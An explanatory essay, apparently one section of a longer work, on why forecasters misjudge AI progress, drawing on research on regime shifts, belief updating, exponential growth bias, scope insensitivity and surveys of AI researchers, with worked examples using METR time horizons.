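Even a forecaster who updates correctly can look slow afterwards. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 5% probability that there has been a shift, and each surprise has a 60% chance of appearing if there has been one and a 20% chance otherwise. There is a 22% chance that the first result is a surprise, which raises the forecast to 14%, and a 78% chance that it isn't, which lowers the forecast to about 3%. Weighted by their chances, these forecasts average 5%, so the expected change is zero. But people who look back only at cases where a shift did occur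 will mostly see forecasts that rose repeatedly, and may conclude that the forecaster underreacted. *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts* (2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, deals with the same problem in economics, where regime shifts can make errors predictable even if forecasters use all the available information rationally. A series of upward revisions to AI forecasts is therefore weak evidence of underreaction by itself.

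Todd's forecasts in early 2025, set halfway between a faster and a slower trend, show how a forecaster can weigh the evidence correctly and still forecast too slow a pace. If a forecaster gives the faster trend a 59% chance and takes a weighted average of the two, the forecast will be only slightly above the halfway point, which will be too slow if the faster trend continues.

### When people underreact to change and when they overreact

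Massey and Wu tested how well people detect regime shifts. In their first experiment, 40 students at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw balls in series of ten. The computer began each series with a bin of mostly red balls, and before each draw it might switch to a bin of mostly blue ones for the rest of the series. The students knew how different the bins were and how likely a switch was, which ranged from 2% to 20% per draw across series. After each draw, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more money for more accurate estimates.

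The students underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 combinations of switch probability and bin contents. Where switches were most likely and the bins differed most, a typical blue ball should have raised their estimate by 23 percentage points but raised it by 12. Where switches were rarest and the bins were most alike, it should have raised their estimate by 6 points but raised it by 2. The shortfall was larger in points in the first case, but larger as a share of the correct revision in the second.

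Massey and Wu ran two further experiments, which gave clearer results. In one, they chose the series of balls so that the correct final answers were the same, between about 40% and 60%, whatever the chance of a switch and the contents of the bins. Students' estimates tended to be too low when switches were likely and the balls were informative, and too high when switches were rare and the balls were not very informative. In the other, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once the probability of a switch having happened passed 50%. On average, they waited until it was 90% when switches were most likely and the balls most informative, but started at 11% when switches were rarest and the balls least informative.

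Massey and Wu call the cause "system neglect". People respond mainly to the signal in front of them and give too little weight to how often change happens and how reliable such signals are. They react similarly everywhere, so they underreact where change is common and overreact where it is rare. Businesses make both kinds of mistake. In the late 1970s the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its lead in the American market. A decade later Xerox saw Japanese manufacturers moving to an X-ray method of making semiconductors and moved significant resources into it, but the industry did not switch.

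Experts on AI had a harder task than the students, because nobody told them how often the pace of progress changes. If they believed it rarely changes, they had good reason to want strong evidence of a change. An expert more plausibly underreacted if they accepted that the field was changing quickly and that the new results were reliable, but still hardly changed their forecast.

### Weak and strong signals

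Later research suggests that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) gave 500 people a version of the chip task with two decks of cards. Earlier experiments had nearly always used fairly strong signals, such as bags with at least 60% of one colour, but this one also included decks that were almost identical. Participants treated a card from one of these decks as more than twice as informative as it was, and treated the strongest signals as about two-thirds as informative as they were. The curve fitted to their answers implies that a card that should make someone 95% sure makes them about 88% sure, and a card that should move them from 50% to 51% moves them to about 52%.

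Their explanation is that people usually know which direction a piece of news should move their beliefs, but not how far. They make a rough estimate of its strength and, knowing that it is rough, adjust it towards a middling value. Participants who had practised more, or who scored higher on a short reasoning test, made smaller errors of both kinds.

The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. When 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning during an imaginary game, they overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, when a basket is stronger evidence about the result. People with money at stake do something similar. In a sports betting market with more than five million transactions, and in about 20 years of prices for options on American shares, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off. In the last two weeks or so before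 the outcome was known, option prices moved by the right amount or too little.

Professional forecasters do not consistently underreact either. According to research summarised in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025), experiments in which people infer a hidden fact mostly find underreaction, but surveys of economic and financial forecasts mostly find overreaction. In these surveys, underreaction is more common for near-term forecasts and when changes in the variable being forecast tend to last.

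People may even underreact and overreact to the same evidence. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), participants given the same information for two tasks underreacted when judging the underlying state but overreacted when forecasting the outcome. Someone could be too slow to accept that AI progress has sped up and still raise their forecast for next year too far after one impressive result. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) offers a model in which people with limited attention overreact when the environment is complicated and the signals are noisy, which describes much AI news.

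If these findings carry over to AI, the direction of the error should depend on the question. A strong result on one benchmark is strong evidence about next year's score on that benchmark, so forecasters would tend to revise that forecast too little. They may revise their forecast of whether AGI will arrive by 2050 too much, because the same result is only weak evidence about that. Exponential growth bias would produce the opposite pattern.

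### How the best forecasters update

The most detailed evidence on how people revise real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) covers 515 of the project's volunteers, who worked alone on 481 questions, mostly about geopolitics. They could change their forecasts whenever they liked, and on average made two per question. A typical revision was 20 percentage points.

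Atanasov and colleagues divided the volunteers into four groups by how often and how far they revised their forecasts on one set of questions, then scored them on a different set. They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so a 50% forecast always scores 0.5.

| How forecasters revised | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent revisions | 0.29 |
| Large, frequent revisions | 0.37 |
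| Small, infrequent revisions | 0.39 |
| Large, infrequent revisions | 0.43 |

A separate analysis covered 175 superforecasters after they had earned that title and joined teams. They made about five forecasts per question and revised them by an average of 11 points.

The small revisions mainly reflected skill rather than causing it. People who made them had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who revised often started out no more accurate than anyone else but became more accurate as a question went on. People who re-entered the same forecast tended to be slightly less accurate.

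There is little sign that the forecasters in this tournament were badly stuck in their views. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final scores as if everyone had made larger or smaller revisions. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones. But making everyone's revisions 20% to 30% larger improved scores by only about 0.3% of the average score, while making them smaller worsened scores by up to 4%. By this test, the forecasters underreacted a little. A different test, which compares how much forecasts move with how much uncertainty they resolve, found that the forecasts moved too much on average.

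A training course of about an hour taught forecasters to find base rates, combine sources of information and update on news. It improved their accuracy by roughly 8% to 10% in each of the four seasons. The evidence for this effect is stronger because the project assigned people to the course at random. Trained forecasters also made revisions that were 12% smaller on average, although the course did not tell them to make smaller ones. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the improvement in accuracy, with a wide margin of error (9% to 55%).

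### Do these habits fail when the trend changes?

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in settings where large shifts are much more common, such as clinical drug trials, where a few highly informative results arrive at long intervals. They doubt that regime shifts would have reversed their findings, because the tournament covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis, and because small revisions were associated with greater accuracy whether or not a question ended in change.

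That is some reassurance, but the fall of a president is a different kind of change from a lasting increase in how fast a technology improves. Presidents have fallen many times, so a forecaster can find a base rate. Also, half of the tournament questions lasted 81 days or less, so "no change" was often a good starting forecast. A forecaster could do very well on such questions without deciding whether a long-term trend had changed.

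In the example of the three surprises, the correct revisions are about 9, 18 and 27 points. The last two are well above the superforecasters' average revision of 11. A skilled forecaster may recognise when a larger revision is necessary, but someone who regarded small revisions as good practice and never moved by more than 11 points at a time would be at about 36% after the third surprise rather than 59%.

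A poor starting forecast is probably a bigger risk than revisions that are too small. Small revisions work well for people whose first forecast is nearly right, and a good first forecast usually comes from a base rate. After a regime shift, the base rate produces a poor first forecast, and small revisions then preserve the error. Revising often should still help, since it gives the forecaster more chances to notice the error, but it doesn't show which past cases still apply. A forecaster of AI in 2025 had only a few months of possibly faster progress to weigh against a much longer record of slower progress.

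## Misjudging exponential growth

A forecaster who has found the right trend can still misjudge where it leads, especially if the growth is exponential. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage in each period, which also means that it takes the same time to double however large it becomes. If it starts at N₀ and its doubling time is d, its size after time t is:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

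Exponential growth can be slow. Savings that grow by 1% a year take about 70 years to double. It can also look unimportant until very late. *Microbial Primer* (2026), an introduction to how epidemics grow, gives the example of an Olympic swimming pool containing a single drop of water. If the amount of water doubles every ten seconds, the pool is only about 1.5% full after five minutes, and it overflows a minute later.

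### Pollution figures and furniture loans

In the classic experiments, reported in Wagenaar and Sagaria's *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), people continued exponential series, such as pollution figures, by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives an example: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the previous one, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026.

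People's predictions curve upwards, but not nearly enough. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that participants in the 1975 experiments answered as if they were applying a constant growth factor, which is the right method, but their exponent was typically less than a fifth of the true one. Someone who used exactly a fifth would multiply by about 1.2 each year instead of 2.7, and would predict about 400 for 1980, less than 2% of the right answer.

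Longer series did not improve people's predictions, but their errors were smaller when the numbers were falling, as in a series that shrinks from 22,026 to 3. Forecasters can often describe the same change either way, for example as rising computing power per dollar or as the falling price of a calculation.

Misjudging growth can also cost people money. In a 1983 survey, American households imagined buying $1,000 of furniture and repaying the dealer in 12 monthly instalments, then estimated the total they would repay and the interest rate it implied. Stango and Zinman (2007), in *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes*, report that over 90% of people underestimated the rate. If the total is $1,200, the true annual rate is about 35% rather than 20%, because the buyer owes the full $1,000 only for the first month and about half of it on average over the year.

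The most biased households paid 3 to 4 percentage points more interest on loans from finance companies after 1981, when a change in the law weakened enforcement of the rules on disclosing interest rates. They did not pay significantly more to banks, which regulators supervised more closely. Stango and Zinman found this even when they compared loans held by the same household, so worse credit risk is unlikely to explain it. Their *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) found that more biased households also borrowed more and saved less. Their work suggests that it helps to make lenders state the interest rate, so that customers do not have to infer it. This remedy is simpler than lessons in mathematics or descriptions based on doubling times, neither of which they tested.

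### Experiments during the pandemic

COVID-19 let researchers compare people's intuitions with exponential growth as it happened. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the past five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and rose in nearly a straight line. On average, they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

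The other two studies tested remedies. In one, half the participants read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, whereas US cases were doubling every three days. The warning reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. In the other study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Those who first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, gave final answers 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number. Both remedies also increased support for social distancing.

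In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) reported a similar experiment, run with 124 German students in November 2020. Students who received a hint to keep doubling the number, and space to write down the steps, gave estimates that were on average 142% higher than those of the other students. Jäckle and Ettensperger also concluded that 10% to 15% of the participants in the American study had probably answered carelessly, often with implausibly high numbers. The exact size of the American result is therefore doubtful, but the German result suggests that working in steps helps.

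In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) tested different wordings on 459 non-STEM students at Swiss universities. The students imagined a country with 974 cases of a disease. Some read that cases were growing by 26% a day, and others that cases were doubling every three days, which is the same rate. Some estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million. They agreed not to use calculators.

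| How the growth was described | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

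Growing from 974 cases to a million takes ten doublings. The students' median estimate implied only about four doublings among those who had read the growth rate, and about eight among those who had read the doubling time. Students also underestimated the benefit of slowing the disease. Cutting the growth rate from 26% to 9% a day would avoid about 985,000 cases in 30 days, but the median answer was 8,600 among students given growth rates and 82,000 among those given doubling times.

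Asking for a date reduced the bias more than any other change in wording. If the same is true of AI, a survey that asks when AI will reach a certain level should get less biased answers than one that asks what level it will reach by a certain year. How past data is presented may also matter. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) reports an international online experiment in which people predicted COVID-19 cases with less bias from a list of numbers than from a graph.

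### How much numeracy and expertise help

The Swiss students' answers show that general education offers little protection against the bias. Knowing about it did not protect them either. Among students who estimated case numbers, 83% of those given the growth rate and 91% of those given the doubling time thought most other participants would underestimate.

Lammers and colleagues cite earlier research that found the bias even among people with more mathematical training or relevant experience, and when participants earned money for accuracy. Still, mathematical knowledge and a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth appears as a straight line, both seem to reduce the error when people extend a curve on a graph. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer distinguish mistakes in arithmetic, which a calculator can fix, from a misunderstanding of how the quantity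 grows, which it can't. They also found that people greatly overestimate the accuracy of their answers.

These experiments tested intuition, so they may reveal little about experts who calculate from a growth rate. Experts who use models can still get exponential growth wrong. Some disease modellers' ranges for US cases in March 2020 proved much too low, although a poor estimate of the growth rate or of the current number of cases could produce the same error. The Swiss students' results are more relevant to an AI researcher who says offhand how good AI will be in ten years than to one who extends a trend on a logarithmic chart.

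### Disbelieving unwelcome conclusions about AI

In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), the business researchers Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner used two experiments to test whether exponential growth bias affects people's views of AI, and whether people also resist conclusions they dislike. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, several hundred people in the United States answered questions about humans and AI decades in the future, such as how positive they would feel if AI were as intelligent as humans in 20 years. Meikle and Bonner concluded that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias, and also reject unwelcome implications of rapid progress, even when they predicted the growth rate themselves. The participants were not AI experts.

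The doctoral dissertation *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018) describes six online studies of the same two ideas. In the most direct test of exponential growth bias, which did not mention AI, 455 people estimated how much a $1 bank deposit would grow to at a fixed annual rate. At 10% a year, 61% of them underestimated the amount after 20 years and 79% underestimated it after 40. At 50% a year, nearly everyone underestimated the amount.

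In another study, 213 people in September 2017 estimated when computers would be able to do various tasks, including four that computers had already done. The median answer for identifying types of cancer was 2030, although Meikle dates that achievement to 2016. The median for beating a professional poker player was 2020, although a computer had done so earlier in 2017. These people had clearly underestimated AI, but perhaps because they hadn't seen the news rather than because of exponential growth bias.

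Another of the studies found the opposite of what Meikle expected. Members of the public gave a 50% chance that AI could do most jobs as well as a typical human by 2040, whereas AI experts in an earlier survey said 2045. For an hour-long Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for human in a typed conversation, the public said 2030 and the experts said 2040. If exponential growth bias made the public expect slow progress, then either it affected the experts at least as much or something else offset it.

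A study of 802 people provides the evidence that people reject the implications of growth rates they chose themselves. Participants chose how many times more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers were improving. The researcher then told them what their answers implied. Someone who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent, and that computers were improving by 50% a year, learned that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. Participants rated their agreement with this conclusion from 1 to 7. Others did the same with chimpanzees in place of humans.

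Average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among the 318 participants who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. Meikle attributes the gap to motivated reasoning by people who would rather computers did not surpass humans. The gap was modest, and the average participant was close to neutral about the conclusion. People could also reasonably doubt that a growth rate would last for 50 years, or that "600,000 times more intelligent" means anything. The comparison with chimpanzees partly addresses those doubts, but participants chose their own starting points, so the two groups may have rated quite different numbers.

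A further study, with 639 people, gives clearer evidence of motivated disbelief, which means disbelieving a conclusion because it is unwelcome. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as a prediction that by 2060 computers would be able to do most of the tasks humans do today. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the statements alone, 4.15 when they included a benefit, such as the freedom to pursue one's passions, and 3.66 when they included a harm, such as mass unemployment. Participants may have had good reasons to think the harms less likely than the benefits, but they were less willing to accept rapid progress when it came with bad news.

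Motivated disbelief is closer to normalcy bias than exponential growth bias is, because it depends on what the conclusion would mean for ordinary life. The two errors also appear to be separate. In the last of the studies, with 909 people, faster growth did not significantly widen the gap between how much people agreed with good outcomes and with bad ones. Motivated disbelief may work differently in AI researchers. Many want their field to succeed and some have money at stake, so their hopes could lead them to predict progress that is too fast.

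### A five-hour time horizon one year later

Suppose the best AI system has a 50% time horizon of five hours, up from two and a half hours seven months ago. Someone who extrapolates linearly will add another two and a half hours every seven months. Someone who expects the horizon to keep doubling every seven months will forecast a longer horizon, and someone who thinks the doubling time has fallen to four months will forecast a much longer one.

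| Assumption | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear growth | 9 hours | 14 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 40 hours | 320 hours |

Exponential growth bias would explain why someone who believed in the seven-month doubling time answered nine hours instead of 16. But a forecaster who answered 16 hours when the result was 40 did the calculation correctly and used the wrong growth rate, so the bias would not explain that error.

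Cotra made the second kind of error in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because of signs that the trend had recently sped up. That median implies doubling about every five months. Doubling every four months would give 40 hours, which was Cotra's 80th percentile, so Cotra gave growth at least that fast only a 20% chance.

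The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came soon afterwards. The model was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Taken literally, the estimate implies a doubling time of two months, but its margin of error was wide enough to include almost no progress. The results on individual tasks were a better reason to revise the forecast. METR's test had 19 software tasks that would take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra thought it implausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Going from five hours to 100 in a year requires a doubling time of less than three months.

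Cotra extrapolated an exponential and still forecast too little growth, so exponential growth bias is a poor explanation for the error. Giving too little weight to a possible regime shift fits better. Todd reports that most members of the forecasting panel described earlier also expected horizons to grow too slowly, but their medians alone can't show whether they misjudged the growth rate or assumed linear growth. Exponential growth bias predicts that errors grow with the length of the forecast, but a wrong doubling time has the same effect. In the table, the gap between the two exponential forecasts grows from 24 hours after one year to 266 hours after two. Telling the two errors apart would require knowing what growth rate the forecaster had assumed.

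The time horizon may also become a worse measure as it gets longer. An hour-long bug fix is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually consists of smaller pieces. Cotra suggests that AI agents able to complete 80-hour tasks consistently might make progress on much larger projects by dividing the work among themselves. If so, measured horizons could rise very quickly without an equally large increase in the ability of a single agent. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months.

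### Why benchmark scores follow an S-curve

Benchmark scores pose a different problem because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose a test has a few easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. As AI systems steadily improve, their scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while the systems can solve only the easiest questions, quickly as they reach the medium ones, and slowly again when only the hardest remain.

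A common way to describe this curve is with odds, the share of questions a system gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. If steady progress doubles the odds each period, a system that starts at 2% will score about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and then 91%. A forecaster who saw the rise from 2% to 4% and expected two more points each period would predict a final score of 20% instead of 91%. One who doubled the score each period would be close at first but soon too high, and would eventually predict a score above 100%.

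Todd blames this for some forecasts that were too low. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. The first two rises both roughly double the odds, while going from 10% to 12% raises them by less than a quarter. A rise from 96% to 98% also roughly doubles the odds, although it looks like a minor improvement.

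Small scores are noisy, however. On a test of 300 questions, going from 2% to 4% means solving 12 questions instead of 6, which could easily be luck. The curve also depends on the mix of questions. If a test has many easy questions and many very hard ones but few in between, scores may stall in the middle even though AI is still improving.

### When exponential growth ends

Exponential growth always ends, which is an obvious objection to extrapolating it. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a technology may run out of money, electricity or ideas. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that a logistic model, in which growth slows as it approaches a limit, may be more appropriate in the long run. People who give low answers to questions about exponential growth might therefore be sensibly allowing for a slowdown.

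The experiments suggest this can't be the whole explanation. The Swiss students gave much lower answers when they read about a 26% growth rate than when they read about doubling every three days, although a slowdown was equally likely in both cases. The bank deposits in Meikle's study grew at a fixed rate by definition, but people still underestimated them.

Real growth often slows down, though. Jäckle and Ettensperger gave students the numbers of confirmed US Covid-19 cases on 22 and 25 March 2020, about 25,000 and 50,000, and asked for the total on 9 April. Doubling every three days gives 1.6 million. Fewer than half a million cases had been confirmed by that date, so a student who calculated correctly would have predicted more than three times the actual number.

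An approaching limit is hard to see from the growth curve alone. Suppose time horizons start at five hours and initially double every four months, but can never exceed 1,000 hours. A logistic curve with that limit reaches about 39 hours after a year, compared with 40 for an exponential. The difference is far too small to detect with estimates as uncertain as METR's. After two years the logistic curve reaches about 243 hours and the exponential 320, but a slightly different doubling time would produce an even larger gap.

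The clearest sign that exponential growth was ending would be a doubling time that kept lengthening over several measurements, bending the line on a logarithmic chart downwards. One disappointing model would not be enough, just as one impressive model does not prove a regime shift. A change in whatever drives the growth could give earlier warning. In March 2025 Todd identified four sources of AI progress: training on more data with more computing power, training by trial and reward, letting models compute for longer before answering, and building software that helps them act as agents. Todd expected all four to keep working through 2028, and reported in October 2026 that they had so far. If one stopped working and nothing replaced it, forecasters would have a specific reason to predict slower growth.

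A benchmark score that levels off near 100% is not a sign that progress is slowing, and a measured time horizon that stops rising may not be one either. Cotra expected METR to struggle to build tasks long enough to measure the best models through the end of 2026. Without such tasks, a slowdown and a further acceleration could look the same.

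## Insensitivity to size and time span

People who misjudge exponential growth usually realise that a longer period calls for a larger estimate, even if their estimate is too small. But people can also ignore the length of the period almost completely, which is a form of scope insensitivity. The best-known evidence for scope insensitivity is about birds and comes from a dispute over an oil spill.

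### What people would pay to save birds

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the government to use contingent valuation in its claim for damages. In this method, researchers ask people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as the survival of wildlife. Exxon paid for research into whether the answers were accurate.

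For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers at two American malls about migratory birds dying in ponds of waste oil. Covering the ponds with nets would save the birds but raise prices. Shoppers read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and said the most their household would pay for them each year.

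| Birds saved each year | Share of the bird population, as described to shoppers | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Saving 100 times as many birds raised the mean amount by only 10%, so the amount per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. Desvousges later recalled being surprised, because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

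The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that people answer such questions by picturing a typical case, or prototype. In a 1999 paper, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade suggest that the shoppers imagined something like an exhausted bird soaked in black oil, and that their feelings about this image determined how much they would pay. The image is the same however many birds are dying. Kahneman and colleagues think the sums were too small for limited budgets to explain the result, though a household might reasonably care less about each extra bird.

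Studies on other subjects have found similar insensitivity to size. British respondents would pay only 29% more for a road safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries. In another experiment, people would pay the same amount to save ten times as many lives.

People do respond to size when something draws their attention to it, such as when they see several sizes one after another. But they tend to add it to their overall impression as just one more feature. In research by Kahneman and Ritov, people rated the importance of declines in various animal populations. A larger decline raised the rating by about the same amount whether the species was popular or not. If people had been multiplying the value of each animal by the number lost, a larger decline would have raised the rating more for the popular species.

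### The economists' objections

The economist Richard Carson, who led the economic part of the government's damage assessment for the spill, thinks the shoppers may have answered sensibly. In *Contingent Valuation* (2012), he points out that they had read that even the largest number was only about 2% of the bird population, and that a professional ecologist might also have seen little difference between the three cases. When another economist, Michael Hanemann, repeated the survey with 1% and 10% of the population at risk, people were willing to pay significantly more to prevent the larger loss.

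A few very high answers also strongly affected the means. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) re-examined a smaller version of the bird study, in which about 30 people answered each question while thinking aloud. The means were $84, $62 and $122. Without the two highest answers, they were $54, $62 and $88, which rise with the number of birds. Carson also found some response to size in the original study after trimming the highest and lowest answers, but still counted that study as evidence of insensitivity.

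Carson reviewed other research and found 30 tests in which separate groups, asked to value different amounts of something, gave significantly different answers. In a survey about pollution off Los Angeles, people said they would pay almost twice as much for the larger of two programmes. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the smaller programme helped two obscure species of fish, while the larger one also helped bald eagles and peregrine falcons. People may have offered more because they liked those birds, not because it helped more species.

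People are not always insensitive to size, but it is harder to say whether they respond to it enough. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) discusses criteria that Desvousges and two co-authors had proposed for deciding this. Few earlier studies had collected enough data to apply them. Economists can disagree about how much more 200,000 birds should be worth than 2,000. Probability estimates are easier to check, because the laws of probability limit how they can change with the time span.

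### The fall of Assad within three or six months

In early 2012, during the Syrian civil war, Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who ran the Good Judgment Project, tested whether forecasters took the time span of a question into account. They asked one group how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime was to fall within three months, and a separate group how likely it was to fall within six.

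| Forecasters | Within three months | Within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% |

Kahneman had predicted that forecasters would ignore the time span. For example, they would weigh the army's defections against the regime's powerful allies and turn their overall impression into a probability without asking how soon the regime might fall. The ordinary forecasters' answers to the Assad question fit this prediction well, though that question was an extreme case. On other questions they responded to the time span, but not enough.

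Suppose an event has the same chance *p* of happening in each period, provided it has not happened already. Its chance of happening within *t* periods is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, it has a 59% chance of not happening in five years (0.9⁵), so the five-year forecast should be 41%. Adding the yearly chances would give 50%, which is too high because it counts some cases more than once.

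| Time span | If the chance is 1% a year | If the chance is 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 10% |
| 5 years | 5% | 41% |
| 10 years | 10% | 65% |
| 20 years | 18% | 88% |

By the same formula, the superforecasters' 15% chance that Assad would fall within three months implies 28% within six, close to their answer of 24%. The ordinary forecasters' 40% implies 64%, far above their answer of 41%. Their two answers imply that if Assad survived the first three months, he would have less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three.

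The chance need not be constant over time. Someone who expected a decisive battle within weeks could defend a large risk at first and a small one afterwards, but it is unlikely that most of the ordinary forecasters had this in mind. The superforecasters may have done better because they considered other time spans without being asked. They were also an unusual group, because the project picked its top performers each year and put them in elite teams, as Mellers and colleagues explain in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015).

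Neglecting the time span can make people expect too much change as well as too little. Assad stayed in power until December 2024, so the ordinary forecasters' main error was giving too high a probability that he would fall within the next few months. Their answer might have been reasonable for a longer period. With AI, someone who applies their impression of the next year to the next decade will expect too little change, and someone who does the reverse will expect too much.

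The first error is worse if the yearly chance is rising, as it may be for a steadily improving technology. Suppose the chance that AI reaches some milestone is 2% in the first year and, if it has not yet done so, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% in the next four years. The chance within five years is 27%. A forecaster who assumed that the chance would stay at 2% a year would say 10%, and one who ignored the time span would say about 2%.

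### Every task or every occupation

The 2023 survey of AI researchers contains a different kind of inconsistency, in which two questions of nearly the same scope received very different answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals or conferences. They asked 1,714 respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", or when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A further question, answered by 774 respondents, was about "full automation of labor", or when machines could be built that would do every occupation better and more cheaply.

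| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform humans at every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Grace and colleagues calculated the dates 2047 and 2116 by fitting a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. People often call these median dates, but they are not the answers of the median researcher.

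Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents' dates for the two are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may also have assumed, despite the instructions, that occupations would count as automated only once employers had replaced the workers. If so, the later date partly reflects a belief that adoption is slow, and some researchers could have believed both forecasts without contradicting themselves.

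Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For this assumption to explain the whole gap, researchers would have to think disruption quite likely. Suppose they gave machines a 75% chance of being able to do every task by 2116 if science continued, and no chance if it did not. They would have to put the chance of disruption at one in three to lower the forecast to 50%.

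The occupation question also came after respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automatable. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common choice. Thinking about a particular difficult job may have made full automation seem further away. This would fit Kahneman's account of prototypes if "every task" made respondents think of routine work and "every occupation" made them think of a surgeon. Thinking about a difficult job might also have corrected an earlier oversight, since machines must master even the hardest task to master every task.

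The gap in years may also exaggerate the disagreement. The average forecast gives full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, a rise of about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, raising every probability by five points would bring the 50% date forward by about ten years, so modest changes of opinion can move distant dates a long way. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average.

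### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also tested two ways of asking about dates. Half the respondents estimated the probability that machines would reach a milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the 50% date was 34 years away in the first group and 17 years away in the second. The 2047 date weights the two groups' answers equally.

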